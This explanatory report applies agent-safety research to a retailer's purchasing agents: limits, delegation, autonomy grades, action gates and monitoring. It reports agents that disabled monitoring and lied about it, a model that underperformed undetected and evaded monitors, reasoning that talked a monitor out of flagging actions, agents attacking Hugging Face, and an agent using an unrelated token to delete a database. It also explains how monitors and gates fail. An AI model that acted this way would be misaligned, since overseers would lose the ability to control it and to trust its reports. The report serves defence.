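The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, already required the missing control. A broker with direct access to an exchange must block orders before they reach the market if they would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also block orders that look wrong in price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so in general it can't leave them to the customer whose trades they limit. It must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule.

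The retailer can use the same design. Its ordering system or bank should reject any order over the limit before it reaches a supplier, and the finance department should control the settings, rather than the agents or the company that sells them. The retailer should also test each limit by trying to exceed it, because the figure on a settings page may not be connected to any control that blocks orders, as with Knight's $2 million limit.

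### Passing authority to other agents

The retailer knows how many agents it has only if they cannot create more. If each of the 40 could start five sub-agents with the same limits as its own, there would be 240 agents and an exposure of $3.6 million. If each sub-agent could start five more, there would be 1,240 agents and an exposure of $18.6 million. A sub-agent should therefore spend from its parent's budget, and the retailer should cap both the number of sub-agents and how many levels of them there can be.

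Authority should also narrow at each step. Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent should pass on only the access the subtask requires. Suppose an agent with permission to spend $5,000 on coffee asks a second agent to compare offers, and the second asks a third to translate one supplier's terms. The second needs to read several offers but not to place orders, and the third needs only one document. If each agent has only the access it needs, someone who deceives the third gains very little.

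One way to enforce this is with a token that agents pass down the chain. Each holder can add restrictions but can't remove those added earlier. Tomašev and colleagues propose such tokens for agents, based on existing designs. They also suggest requiring separate permission to delegate, because an agent that is good at buying coffee may be poor at judging whether another agent is trustworthy.

One proposal for long chains of delegation is to add "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Stopping to ask is easier to put into practice. An agent has no money to pay damages, so its acceptance of liability only means something if the company that operates it has agreed to pay.

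The agent at the other end also needs to know whose authority it is dealing with. If an agent orders $4,000 worth of coffee in the retailer's name, the supplier has to establish that it really represents the retailer and may spend that much. South and colleagues would extend the systems that people already use to log in to one website with an account from another. The agent would carry three digital documents:

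- an ID token for the person or organisation that it represents
- an ID token for the agent itself, which can also describe its abilities and limitations
- a delegation token, signed by the principal, which links the other two and states what the agent may do and when its authority expires

The supplier can verify the agent's tokens with the service that issued the identities. It then learns who granted the agent's authority and how far that authority extends, but not whether the order is sensible. A deceived agent still carries the same valid tokens. The supplier also wants the sale, so it has little reason to look for a limit that would prevent it. The retailer could give the supplier a reason to check by agreeing with it in the supply contract that orders beyond the token's limit are not binding.

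Verification becomes harder when a task passes through several agents. Lotfi and Karim explain that the Agent2Agent protocol does not carry the original principal's identity from one step to the next, so each agent can identify only the agent that contacted it directly. Standards for signed delegation chains exist, as do ways to prevent one agent from reusing another's credentials, but agent protocols make both optional. Until protocols require them, the supplier cannot assume that an agent two steps away from the retailer has the authority it claims.

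In the payment protocol AP2, a principal signs a mandate that caps what an agent can spend. Tomašev and colleagues value the cap for limiting losses but note that AP2 has no built-in way to recover money once the agent has paid.

### Grading an agent's autonomy

A company with many agents and tasks may want a few standard grades of autonomy instead of deciding separately about each agent. Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled underwater work.

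Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent's autonomy by the role its user plays. An *operator* directs the work and gets the agent's help on request. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* is involved only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential. An *observer* can only watch or switch everything off. The retailer's purchasing agents would be at the fourth level, with employees as approvers, if they refer only large or suspicious orders to employees.

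Other scales measure different things. In *Levels of AGI*, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, Morris and colleagues describe the AI's role and expect autonomy to rise as AI becomes more capable. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) covers how authority is divided between people and AI. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) look at how much of a program's behaviour the model controls.

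| Scale | What it grades | What level 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The agent leads and the user advises |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | People and AI work together as equals |
| Mitchell and colleagues | What the model controls | The model chooses a tool and how to use it |

A supplier that advertises a "level 3 agent" therefore tells the retailer little unless it names the scale. Feng and colleagues' scale is the most useful for the retailer because it treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability. A very capable agent can still be required to consult someone before every order. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of tools an agent can use. An agent that runs unattended but can use only a calculator is highly autonomous and fairly harmless. The retailer needs to set both an autonomy level and a list of permissions.

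A grade can also overstate how much control people have. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that needs approval may be about as risky as one that doesn't, if a user can allow the dangerous action just by saying yes. Claude Code users approve nearly every request they see, so a fourth-level agent may in practice be close to a fifth-level one.

### Evidence for a higher grade

Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*. A developer would give an outside body a working agent and a documented argument that the agent acts at no more than a given level of autonomy. The outside body would run its own tests and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and a change to any of these could require a new one. Requiring a new check after such changes makes sense for the retailer too, because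 a new model may behave differently in the same job.

They also suggest measuring an agent's level by how much help it needs to reach a chosen success rate on a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks with no help. If it falls short, the testers let a user approve or reject its actions, then give advice, and so on until it succeeds.

This measures whether the agent can manage alone, which is weaker evidence than the retailer needs. An agent that gets 99% of its orders right would pass most tests of this kind, but 40 such agents placing a total of 240 orders an hour would make more than two mistakes an hour, and the success rate does not show how expensive those mistakes are. A better test would include impossible tasks, such as buying a discontinued product, and would count every attempt to exceed the agent's authority, because much of the trouble at OpenAI in July began with tasks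 that no agent had solved.

An agent's good record is useful evidence if it comes from similar tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest strict value caps for agents that have not yet earned trust and looser ones for those with a good reputation, but they warn that an agent can improve its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk work. A thousand correct orders for printer paper are weak evidence of how an agent would negotiate a contract with a new supplier. The retailer could raise one limit at a time and recalculate its potential loss before each step. Raising the order cap from $1,000 to $2,000, for example, doubles the potential loss, so the evidence for that step should be about orders of that size.

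### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build agents at the top of their scale, which can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They wrote this at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked 17 months later.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more control people give up to an agent, the more can go wrong. Language models make mistakes that look correct. In a system with fixed steps, such a mistake may lead the system to choose the wrong tool. In an agent that plans several steps, it affects every later step. If an agent is free to write and run any code, there is no limit to what could result, and the agent could even override the controls that people rely on to correct it. Misplaced trust adds to the risk because people check a system less when they believe it is safe. Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy has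 benefits, since an agent that needs less guidance can help with more, but they think *semi-autonomous* systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

They argued this from a review of research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Later evidence supports some of their worries. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) documented ten substantial vulnerabilities in autonomous agents during a two-week experiment, and concluded that such systems are unpredictable and hard to control. Because the experiment was a search for weaknesses, it doesn't show how often they would matter in ordinary use.

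*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) replies that the dangers are real but that agents can be limited. It proposes that they act within a delegated scope, with verified credentials and a duty to serve their principals' interests. This is closer to Mitchell and colleagues' position than it first appears, because they would call an agent that stays within such a scope only semi-autonomous.

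Feng and colleagues go further and name two situations in which a fully autonomous agent might be justified. One is work so complex that people would make the result worse by intervening. The other is a closed environment where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. The July attack weakens the second example, since OpenAI's agents were in a supposedly closed environment. Feng and colleagues also define "fully autonomous" differently. Their fully autonomous agent still has an emergency off-switch, whereas Mitchell and colleagues are most concerned about agents that could override human control altogether.

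*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) takes a third position, on agents that adjust their own objectives. It argues that an agent with two conflicting goals might only need to change their relative importance within set bounds, which requires much less than full autonomy. For instance, the retailer could let an agent decide whether faster delivery justifies a 3% higher price, but not whether to exceed its budget. The paper concedes that the line may be hard to draw and that the risk may not be worth taking.

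The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the bounds will hold. An agent can have a great deal of freedom inside bounds that hold, but if they fail, a semi-autonomous agent can become fully autonomous without anyone deciding that it should. Mitchell and colleagues' case is strongest against letting an agent change its own limits, because the limits then no longer protect against its mistakes. Purchasing agents don't need to change their limits or run code of their own choosing, so the retailer can rule out both with almost no loss of usefulness.

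## Checking each action before it takes effect

The $5,000 limit allows a $4,800 order for coffee that the retailer doesn't need, so the retailer needs a gate to catch the order before it goes through.

### One order's path through a gate

Suppose an agent is trying to buy 800 bags of coffee at $6 each. It cannot place the order itself, so it sends the gate a proposal with separate fields for the product, quantity, price, supplier and bank account.

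The gate then looks up the facts that decide whether the order makes sense. It reads the stock record, including goods already on order, the bank details that the supplier has confirmed, and the amount the agent has spent that day. It takes none of these facts from the agent. Then it applies its rules and does one of four things:

- It *allows* the order if it finds no problem.
- It *blocks* the order if the supplier is not on the approved list, and tells the agent why.
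- It *alters* the order if 500 bags are already on their way, by cutting the quantity to 300.
- It *refers* the order to an employee if the supplier's bank details changed that morning.

Finally, the gate records the proposal, the facts it read, the rule it applied and the decision. It should do this for orders it allows too, because its worst mistakes will be among them.

Facts can change between the check and the action. If an employee takes three hours to approve a referred order, another agent may have bought coffee in the meantime, so the gate should check the facts again just before the order goes out. Blocking every order whose facts have changed would be excessive, since an order is still fine if the price has fallen by a cent. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) separates changes that invalidate an action from changes that don't matter.

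### Why the gate must be the only route

The check has to be outside the agent, or the agent could approve a bad order through the same misjudgment that produced it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) places the check between the agent's planning and the software that carries out its tool calls. There the check receives the call itself, not the agent's description of it, so its information stays accurate even if someone has manipulated the agent.

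A gate also does little good if the agent can reach the ordering system without going through it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. The retailer's best protection is to give only the gate a login to the ordering system. The agent can then only propose orders, and no other login it finds will let it place one.

Designers can easily leave a path through a workflow that avoids a check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a program called AgentProof that examines an agent's planned workflow before it runs. Of the 18 workflows AgentProof examined, 55% failed a policy requiring human approval. This kind of test only works for workflows laid out in advance, and most agents choose each step as they go.

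Because the gate is the only route for orders, none go out if it crashes. That protects the retailer's money but eventually empties its shelves. An older design in control engineering deals with a similar problem.

### Simplex and shielding

Lui Sha described the *Simplex architecture* in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better, while a simple controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly, stands by. A third component monitors the system's state and switches control to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the system. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller for normal use and a second one based on the older 747's control laws. Nobody has to prove that the complex controller is correct, because safety depends on the simple controller and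 the switching component.

*Shielding* applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Engineers specify what must never happen and use a model of the environment to work out which actions could lead to it. Software called a shield then blocks those actions or replaces them with safe ones.

Both designs need a way to predict an action's consequences. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that shielding assumes knowledge of how the environment behaves, and that this assumption fails in the environments of language-model agents. We can use physics to predict where an aircraft will be in one second, but we have no comparable way to predict how a supplier's agent will respond to an offer.

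Other Simplex assumptions also fail for AI agents. Simplex needs a measurable boundary between safe and unsafe states, such as a maximum angle, but no instrument measures whether a contract is a bad deal. It also needs a fallback that is always available, but an agent that has already sent a misleading email can't return to a safe state the way an aircraft can return to level flight. Finally, it assumes that the system being checked, like an autopilot, won't look for ways around its backup, but OpenAI's agents in July 2026 put a lot of effort into getting around obstacles.

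The retailer can still use the idea for routine purchases. Its simple controller could be a single rule that orders another week's supply of coffee from the usual supplier at the contract price when less than a week's supply remains. This rule could take over when the agents are suspended or the gate keeps blocking them. It would never find a lower price, but an employee could understand it completely and it would keep coffee on the shelves. Negotiating with a new supplier has no such simple substitute, so the fallback there is to wait for a person.

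### Fixed rules, compiled rules and model judges

Gates differ mainly in how they decide. People can write the rules, a program can derive them from a written policy, or a language model can judge each action.

| Kind of gate | Coverage | False blocks | Delay | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Only cases that somebody wrote a rule for | Few if the rules are precise | Often milliseconds | The same facts always lead to the same decision |
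| Rules compiled from policy text | The parts of the policy that the translation captured | Depend on the translation and on how the gate establishes facts | Short, unless a model has to establish the facts | The logic is sound, but the rules or facts may be wrong |
| Model-based judge | Cases that nobody foresaw, if the judge recognises them | Vary with the model and its instructions | At least one model call for each action it judges | None |

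Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for fixed rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. The response can be to stop, to ask the user, to carry out a different action or to have a language model reconsider. Their example is a rule that asks the user before an agent transfers money to anyone outside the family. The retailer's rule for changed bank details would look roughly like this:

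```
rule @inspect_bank_details
trigger PlaceOrder
check
  !bank_details_confirmed
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

Anyone at the retailer can understand what this rule is supposed to do. Most of the difficulty is in implementing the condition, because somebody has to write code that decides whether the bank details are confirmed, and that code needs a reliable record to check.

Wang and colleagues report that their rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by programming agents. The rules also prevented every hazardous action in tests of household robots and every traffic violation in tests of self-driving cars. Checking them took milliseconds. The results are strong, but the dangers in such tests are known in advance. A retailer may have no rule for a kind of fraud it has never experienced.

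When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, about 96% of the household-robot actions they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. In the driving tests, they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. A model can therefore save people some work drafting rules, but people still have to look for what the rules miss.

### Translating a policy into rules

Most companies already have their rules in ordinary prose. *QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) turns such a policy into logic before the agents start. "Do not publish sensitive information" becomes

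not (sensitive information and publishing),

where each half is a statement that can be true or false at a given moment. When an agent tries to publish a password, both statements are true, so the action breaks the rule.

At runtime, QuadSentinel examines the agents' actions and the messages between them. One component decides which statements are currently true. To save time, it updates only the statements most relevant to the current message or action, plus any that the rules for the tool require. A second component applies the logic to these statements. A third keeps a risk score for each agent, which rises after suspicious behaviour and makes the checks on that agent stricter. A fourth, the referee, decides whether to block the message or action. A small language model decides first, and a larger one reviews every decision to block.

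Language models decide which statements are true and whether to block an action, so the guarantee is weaker than the logic suggests. If a model fails to recognise a password as sensitive, the rule will not stop the agent from publishing it.

Yang and colleagues tested QuadSentinel on tasks in business software and on AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks with harmless counterparts. On the business tasks it blocked 3.4% of safe cases, compared with 4.4% for ShieldAgent, an earlier system, and 24.2% for a policy written into the agent's prompt. On AgentHarm it blocked 85.2% of harmful cases and 2.3% of safe ones. Refusals by the agent's own model also counted as blocks, so some of the blocks came from the agents rather than from QuadSentinel.

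Without the larger model's review, QuadSentinel blocked every harmful case in AgentHarm but also 34.1% of the safe ones. Reviewing only the decisions to block can reduce false alarms, but it can't catch a harmful action that the small model allowed. For actions that can't be undone, the retailer might prefer to refer disputed cases to a person.

A 2.3% false-block rate may also be less impressive in practice than it sounds. Suppose the retailer's agents place 960 orders a day and one of them is harmful. At AgentHarm's rates, the gate would wrongly block about 22 good orders a day and catch the harmful one 85% of the time. Fewer than 4% of the blocked orders would be harmful, compared with 97% in the test, where half the cases were harmful. Some gates do much worse. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites earlier work on formal monitors that caught most attacks but also raised an alarm in 29.3%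 of harmless runs.

QuadSentinel increased the agents' running time on AgentHarm by about a third and nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed. A purchasing agent can easily wait a few more seconds per order, but the retailer would pay for the extra processing each time.

Translation may be the weakest step. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, the model that translated QuadSentinel's policies, described tasks in a formal planning language. Its output was valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Planning problems are more complicated than most purchasing rules, so the danger for the retailer is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. But a valid rule with the wrong meaning is hard to notice. If "new supplier" in the policy means one the retailer has never paid, and the translation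 treats it as one added in the past month, the gate will consistently enforce the wrong rule. An employee should test each translated rule on a few orders whose correct outcome is obvious.

### MAS-Guard

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed rules with model judges and covers systems with several agents. Part of it works inside each agent's software, where language models check user messages and tool outputs for malicious instructions. They also judge whether the user's request supports an action that would change something.

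The other part checks what passes between agents. The system's owner writes a *charter* for each agent, which describes its role, what it may send and receive, and what it may do. Ordinary code checks routes, message formats and declared abilities, while a language model checks whether the content fits the agent's role. In one test, an agent was supposed to prepare a quiz for one student, but a request expanded the task to include all students' records. The agent's internal checks and the fixed rules let the request through, but the model that compared it with the charter blocked it.

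MAS-Guard can allow an action, ask the agent to reconsider it, ask the user to confirm it, or block it. If its checks disagree, it applies the strictest decision. Its judges run on a different model from the agents, which should make them less likely to share the agents' mistakes.

Kachuee and colleagues at Oracle tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks with agents based on three models. It reduced the share of successful attacks by 71.5–86.3% across the three models.

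| Agent's model | Successful attacks without MAS-Guard | With MAS-Guard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% | 4.8% | 82.3% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | About 31% | 4.2% | 86.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | About 31% | 8.8% | 71.5% |

The agents' performance on harmless tasks did not fall below the limit the researchers had set, which was the lower end of the unguarded system's 95% confidence interval. Several competing guards prevented many attacks but made the agents noticeably worse at their work.

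The overall reduction depends heavily on one benchmark. OverThink, whose attacks make a model do needless reasoning, supplies 2,324 of the 6,615 attacks, about 35%. MAS-Guard stopped all of them for GPT-5.6-Terra, but a much simpler method that marks untrusted text stopped nearly all of them too. Excluding OverThink, MAS-Guard reduced the attack success rate for that model from 23.0% to 7.5%, a reduction of about 68% instead of 82%. On Agent Security Bench, where an attack succeeds if the agent runs a malicious tool, MAS-Guard reduced the rate from 44.6% to 13.2%.

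By themselves, MAS-Guard's fixed rules reduced successful attacks only from 27.1% to 26.4%, while the checks inside the agents reduced them to 7.8%. Other fixed rules could still be useful. MAS-Guard's rules check things like whether one agent may send another a certain type of message, so an attack can pass them by using a permitted route and a correct format. A rule that compares a bank account with the supplier's confirmed details checks something much more directly related to the harm.

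The benchmarks also leave out several things that matter to the retailer. They measure attacks, so they provide little evidence about accidental mistakes, such as ordering the same coffee twice. The overall score does not weight attacks by the damage they would do. The researchers measured useful work only on harmless tasks, so the results don't show how often the agents finish legitimate work while under attack.

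The charters could also make the results look better than they would be in practice. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote them using each benchmark's documentation and sample tasks, which the researchers kept separate from the test, but a company writing its own charters would have no benchmark describing the attacks it will face. MAS-Guard also relies on trustworthy software to coordinate the agents, and it has no access to the internals of agents that belong to someone else, such as the suppliers'.

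### When every step is permitted

All these gates can fail if they check each action separately, because permitted actions can add up to something harmful. Suppose the retailer's gate refers every order above $1,000 to an employee. An agent that needs $4,800 worth of coffee places five orders for $960 each, and all five pass. The agent may do this without intending to deceive anyone, for example because it has found that small orders arrive sooner.

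Lotfi, Karim and colleagues give an example from telecommunications that involves no attacker. An agent that divides up a mobile network's capacity repeatedly takes a little from the emergency services. Each change passes the local checks, but together the changes leave them without enough capacity to recover within the required time. In a medical example, also without an attacker, an agent brings forward several hospital discharges, each with a good reason, until the total time patients spend under observation falls below what the rules require.

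A running total would solve the coffee problem, and the gate could count a day's orders from the same supplier as one. Other sequences require the gate to combine different kinds of facts. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans medical evacuation flights for an army. The agent obtains the protected medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and later changes the cargo list. The cargo type is still set to "cargo", but the written description mentions ammunition. Each step looked acceptable by itself, but the flight would misuse the medical marking if the aircraft crossed the line.

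To recognise this, their system keeps a history of the agent's actions and checks three things together: where people, goods and data are or could go, what happened earlier and when, and the content of the text. It tries each proposed action on a copy of its record of the situation and, if the result would break a rule, blocks the action before anything changes in the real system. The retailer's gate could do the same by adding each proposed order to a copy of its stock and spending records and checking the totals.

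In simulations of two military tasks and one civilian task, the complete system prevented every attack with no observed false alarms. Leaving out any one of the three kinds of check allowed a substantial share of attacks to succeed. Each check took microseconds, partly because the system does not query a large model for every action. But Kekatos and colleagues found that protection fails when some of the agent's tools are outside the system's view or when someone can forge the evidence it uses. A simulation whose designers know all the tools and rules is a favourable test for such a system.

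### When blocking leaves the task unsafe

Blocking a harmful action does not give the agent a safe way to finish its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 2,970 simulated customer service conversations for an airline and a shop, using two fairly small language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Some agents acted directly, while others had to submit each action to a reviewer, which ran on the same model as the agent and could reject the action up to three times.

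In the shop, the reviewer intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's proposals that broke the rules. But the agent completed only 0.6% of tasks correctly without a violation, and another 20.9% correctly while breaking a rule. In nearly all its violations there, the agent used customer or order details it had made up.

The high interception rate is hard to reconcile with so many violations. The system let the last proposal through after three rejections, which a real gate should never do, but this happened in only 28 conversations, so a more likely explanation is that the reviewer and the later audit caught different things. The reviewer judged the text of a proposal, and Sah and colleagues note that such reviewers struggle to tell where an identifier came from. They propose that ordinary software reject any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. The retailer's gate could apply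 this check to supplier numbers and bank accounts.

Dantas and colleagues treat this gap between safe actions and safe tasks as one of the most important findings in their review, and they list the claim that enforcement reduces the rate of safe success. Sah and colleagues' results don't support that claim. Without a reviewer, GPT-OSS-20B completed none of the shop tasks safely. GLM-4-9B completed 2.6% safely without a reviewer and 2.9% with the reviewer that knew the rules. Because the agents were bad at the job either way, the experiment shows that a gate doesn't make an incompetent agent competent, but it doesn't show that the gate made the agents less safe.

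Agents with a reviewer needed 1.6–2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0–2.8 times as much text as agents without one. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest rating for certainty because it comes from a single study in one kind of setting. Larger models might recover better after the reviewer blocks an action.

How the gate responds may matter as much as what it detects. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that makes the model produce a tool call that complies with the rules instead of only rejecting one that doesn't. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks completed from 66.1% to 70.6%. Altering an order has the same advantage over blocking it. If the retailer's gate cuts an order from 800 bags to 300, the coffee still arrives and the agent has no reason to try again. However, altering is only safe when the correction is obvious.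 If the gate replaced a suspicious supplier with another, for example, it would be making a purchasing decision.

### Combining checks at three stages

A gate can also fail because it checks too early. Bensalem and colleagues argue that checking at a single stage cannot be enough, since some of the necessary facts do not exist yet. Their example is a care robot that must visit three rooms without disturbing anyone's rest. Before it starts, one layer of checks can reject a plan that enters a room during rest hours. A second layer, which uses sensors, can detect that a room is closed for a medical procedure. A third must control the robot's speed and movements as it goes.

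The retailer could similarly check an agent's weekly plan against the budget, check the stock and the supplier when the agent places each order, and confirm that the delivery and invoice match before paying. One program could do all three. Bensalem and colleagues would reply that such a program contains the three layers, so their argument is for checking at three different times and does not require three separate products.

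They also show how to combine the layers' reliability. If the layers achieve their goals with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the probability that all three do is at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2.

If each layer has a 99% guarantee, at least 97% of plans meet all three goals. Unlike a calculation that multiplies failure rates, this bound holds even if the layers' failures have a common cause. But if the bound applied to each order and the agents placed their maximum of 240 an hour, about seven orders an hour could still violate at least one goal.

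Bensalem and colleagues propose this design without testing it, and the probabilities would be hard to obtain. An agent's actions influence one another, so its past record is not a series of independent trials, and the probabilities may change when the company installs a new model or the market shifts. Bensalem and colleagues also leave extending the design to several agents as an open problem. This is a serious gap for the retailer, because all three layers could let duplicate coffee orders through.

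## Monitoring agents while they run

The retailer's 40 agents make 480,000 tool calls a day, but the gate examines at most 5,760 orders. Most of the other calls are searches, database lookups and messages to suppliers, which no gate examines. A monitor can cover all the calls, and it can look back over days of an agent's work.

### What to record, and where

Recording everything that agents do can be expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and look up their credit histories. Keeping every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents would cost too much to be practical, and the data is split among several companies that don't share it. Srikumar and Nguyen suggest keeping more detailed records for high-stakes work and agreeing on a common format that lists the model called, the tools used and the data accessed.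 The industry is still far from this. In March 2026 the US standards institute NIST found fragmented logs and no widely accepted standards for monitoring tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*.

The retailer could start by logging every tool call, recording the time, the agent, the login it used, the exact call and the result. At two kilobytes per entry, the log would grow by about one gigabyte a day, which costs very little to store. The text that agents read and write takes up far more space, so the retailer might delete it after a few weeks unless an alert refers to it. The log should include refused calls, because a series of refusals can be the first sign of trouble.

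Another way to save money is to review only a sample, which works well for measuring common problems but badly for finding rare ones. Anthropic reviewed only 0.2% of one part of its internal traffic, and the incidents in its cybersecurity tests happened in that part, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). Suppose one in 50,000 of the retailer's tool calls is harmful, or about ten a day. A 0.2% sample would contain 960 calls a day and include a harmful one about once every 52 days.

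The record also has to be kept where the agents can't tamper with it. The retailer can have its gate, ordering system and network equipment write the entries and send them immediately to a storage service that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. No agent should have a login for that service. Suppliers' order confirmations provide a second record. If a supplier confirms an order that the gate never recorded, that order bypassed the gate.

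The monitor's settings need the same protection. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off its alerts during two programming tasks. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Agents that work on a company's software may well have legitimate access to the code of its monitors, so a person needs to approve changes to that code.

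### Four sources of evidence

A monitor can use what the agent did, what it wrote while reasoning, what happened inside the model, and what the agent says it did.

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and network logs | What the agent did and which systems it contacted | Often leave the purpose unclear | Whoever runs the systems the agent acts on |
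| Written reasoning | Plans and motives, sometimes before the action | The agent may leave things out, or persuade the monitor | Customers whose AI supplier lets them see it |
| Internal activations | Patterns linked to misbehaviour | May miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour | Whoever runs the model |
| The agent's own account | What the agent claims, and so what to verify | May be false | Anyone |

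*Activations* are the numbers inside a model as it processes text. OpenAI trains small classifiers, called probes, to recognise worrying patterns in them. Probes need little computing power, so OpenAI uses them as the first layer of much of its monitoring. It has tuned them to catch as many cases as possible, even though this causes false alarms. The company Goodfire sells a similar tool, which Inc. Russia says is appealing because internal signals are harder to fake than outward behaviour. The retailer cannot read the activations of a model it rents over the internet, so it would have to rely on the AI company's probes.

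The agent's own account is the weakest of the four. In one of the October incidents, an agent removed OpenAI's monitoring and then told the user it hadn't, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. If an agent reports that it cancelled a duplicate order, the monitor should check the supplier's confirmations for the cancellation.

### How far to trust written reasoning

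Reasoning has been the most revealing source so far, because agents have often written down their plans. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring it but warned that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to do it may easily be lost. During the July 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents wrote openly about their plans. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

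According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI measured control by how often a model followed instructions about the form of its reasoning. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures come from Astra's system card, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes at length.

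OpenAI compared a monitor that had access only to the model's reasoning, one that had access only to its actions, and one that had access to both. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. In these tasks, the monitors with access to actions were much harder to evade than the one with access only to reasoning.

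OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. When it gave Astra extra mathematics problems to solve in secret, a monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions always noticed. So the danger seems greatest in tasks that Astra can do with little or no written reasoning, though it is uncertain how many such tasks there are. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that an agent could also use its written reasoning for harmless-looking parts of a harmful plan, such as working out a timetable.

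Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, now works at OpenAI and attributes Astra's drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. If he is right, later models will probably be even harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for that explanation alone and suggests other causes, including a design change that lets the model do more processing without writing anything down. OpenAI says this change had little effect. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about its effect on Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

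The change also makes some of Astra's good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as better alignment, and it may be, but the number of flags would also fall if the monitor had less to see. A count based only on actions would be stronger evidence of better alignment.

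Easy-to-read reasoning can also mislead a monitor. According to Diario TI, METR found that in an incident with Anthropic's model Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The reasoning apparently convinced the monitor that the actions were justified. This is one incident, but it is a good reason for monitors to judge an action before reading the agent's explanation, as the gate does.

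For now, it seems best to treat an agent's reasoning as one-sided evidence. If an agent writes that it plans to split an order to avoid review, the retailer should investigate at once. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and it is weaker with Astra than it was with GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns more broadly that many monitoring techniques have poorly understood limits and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

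### What to look for

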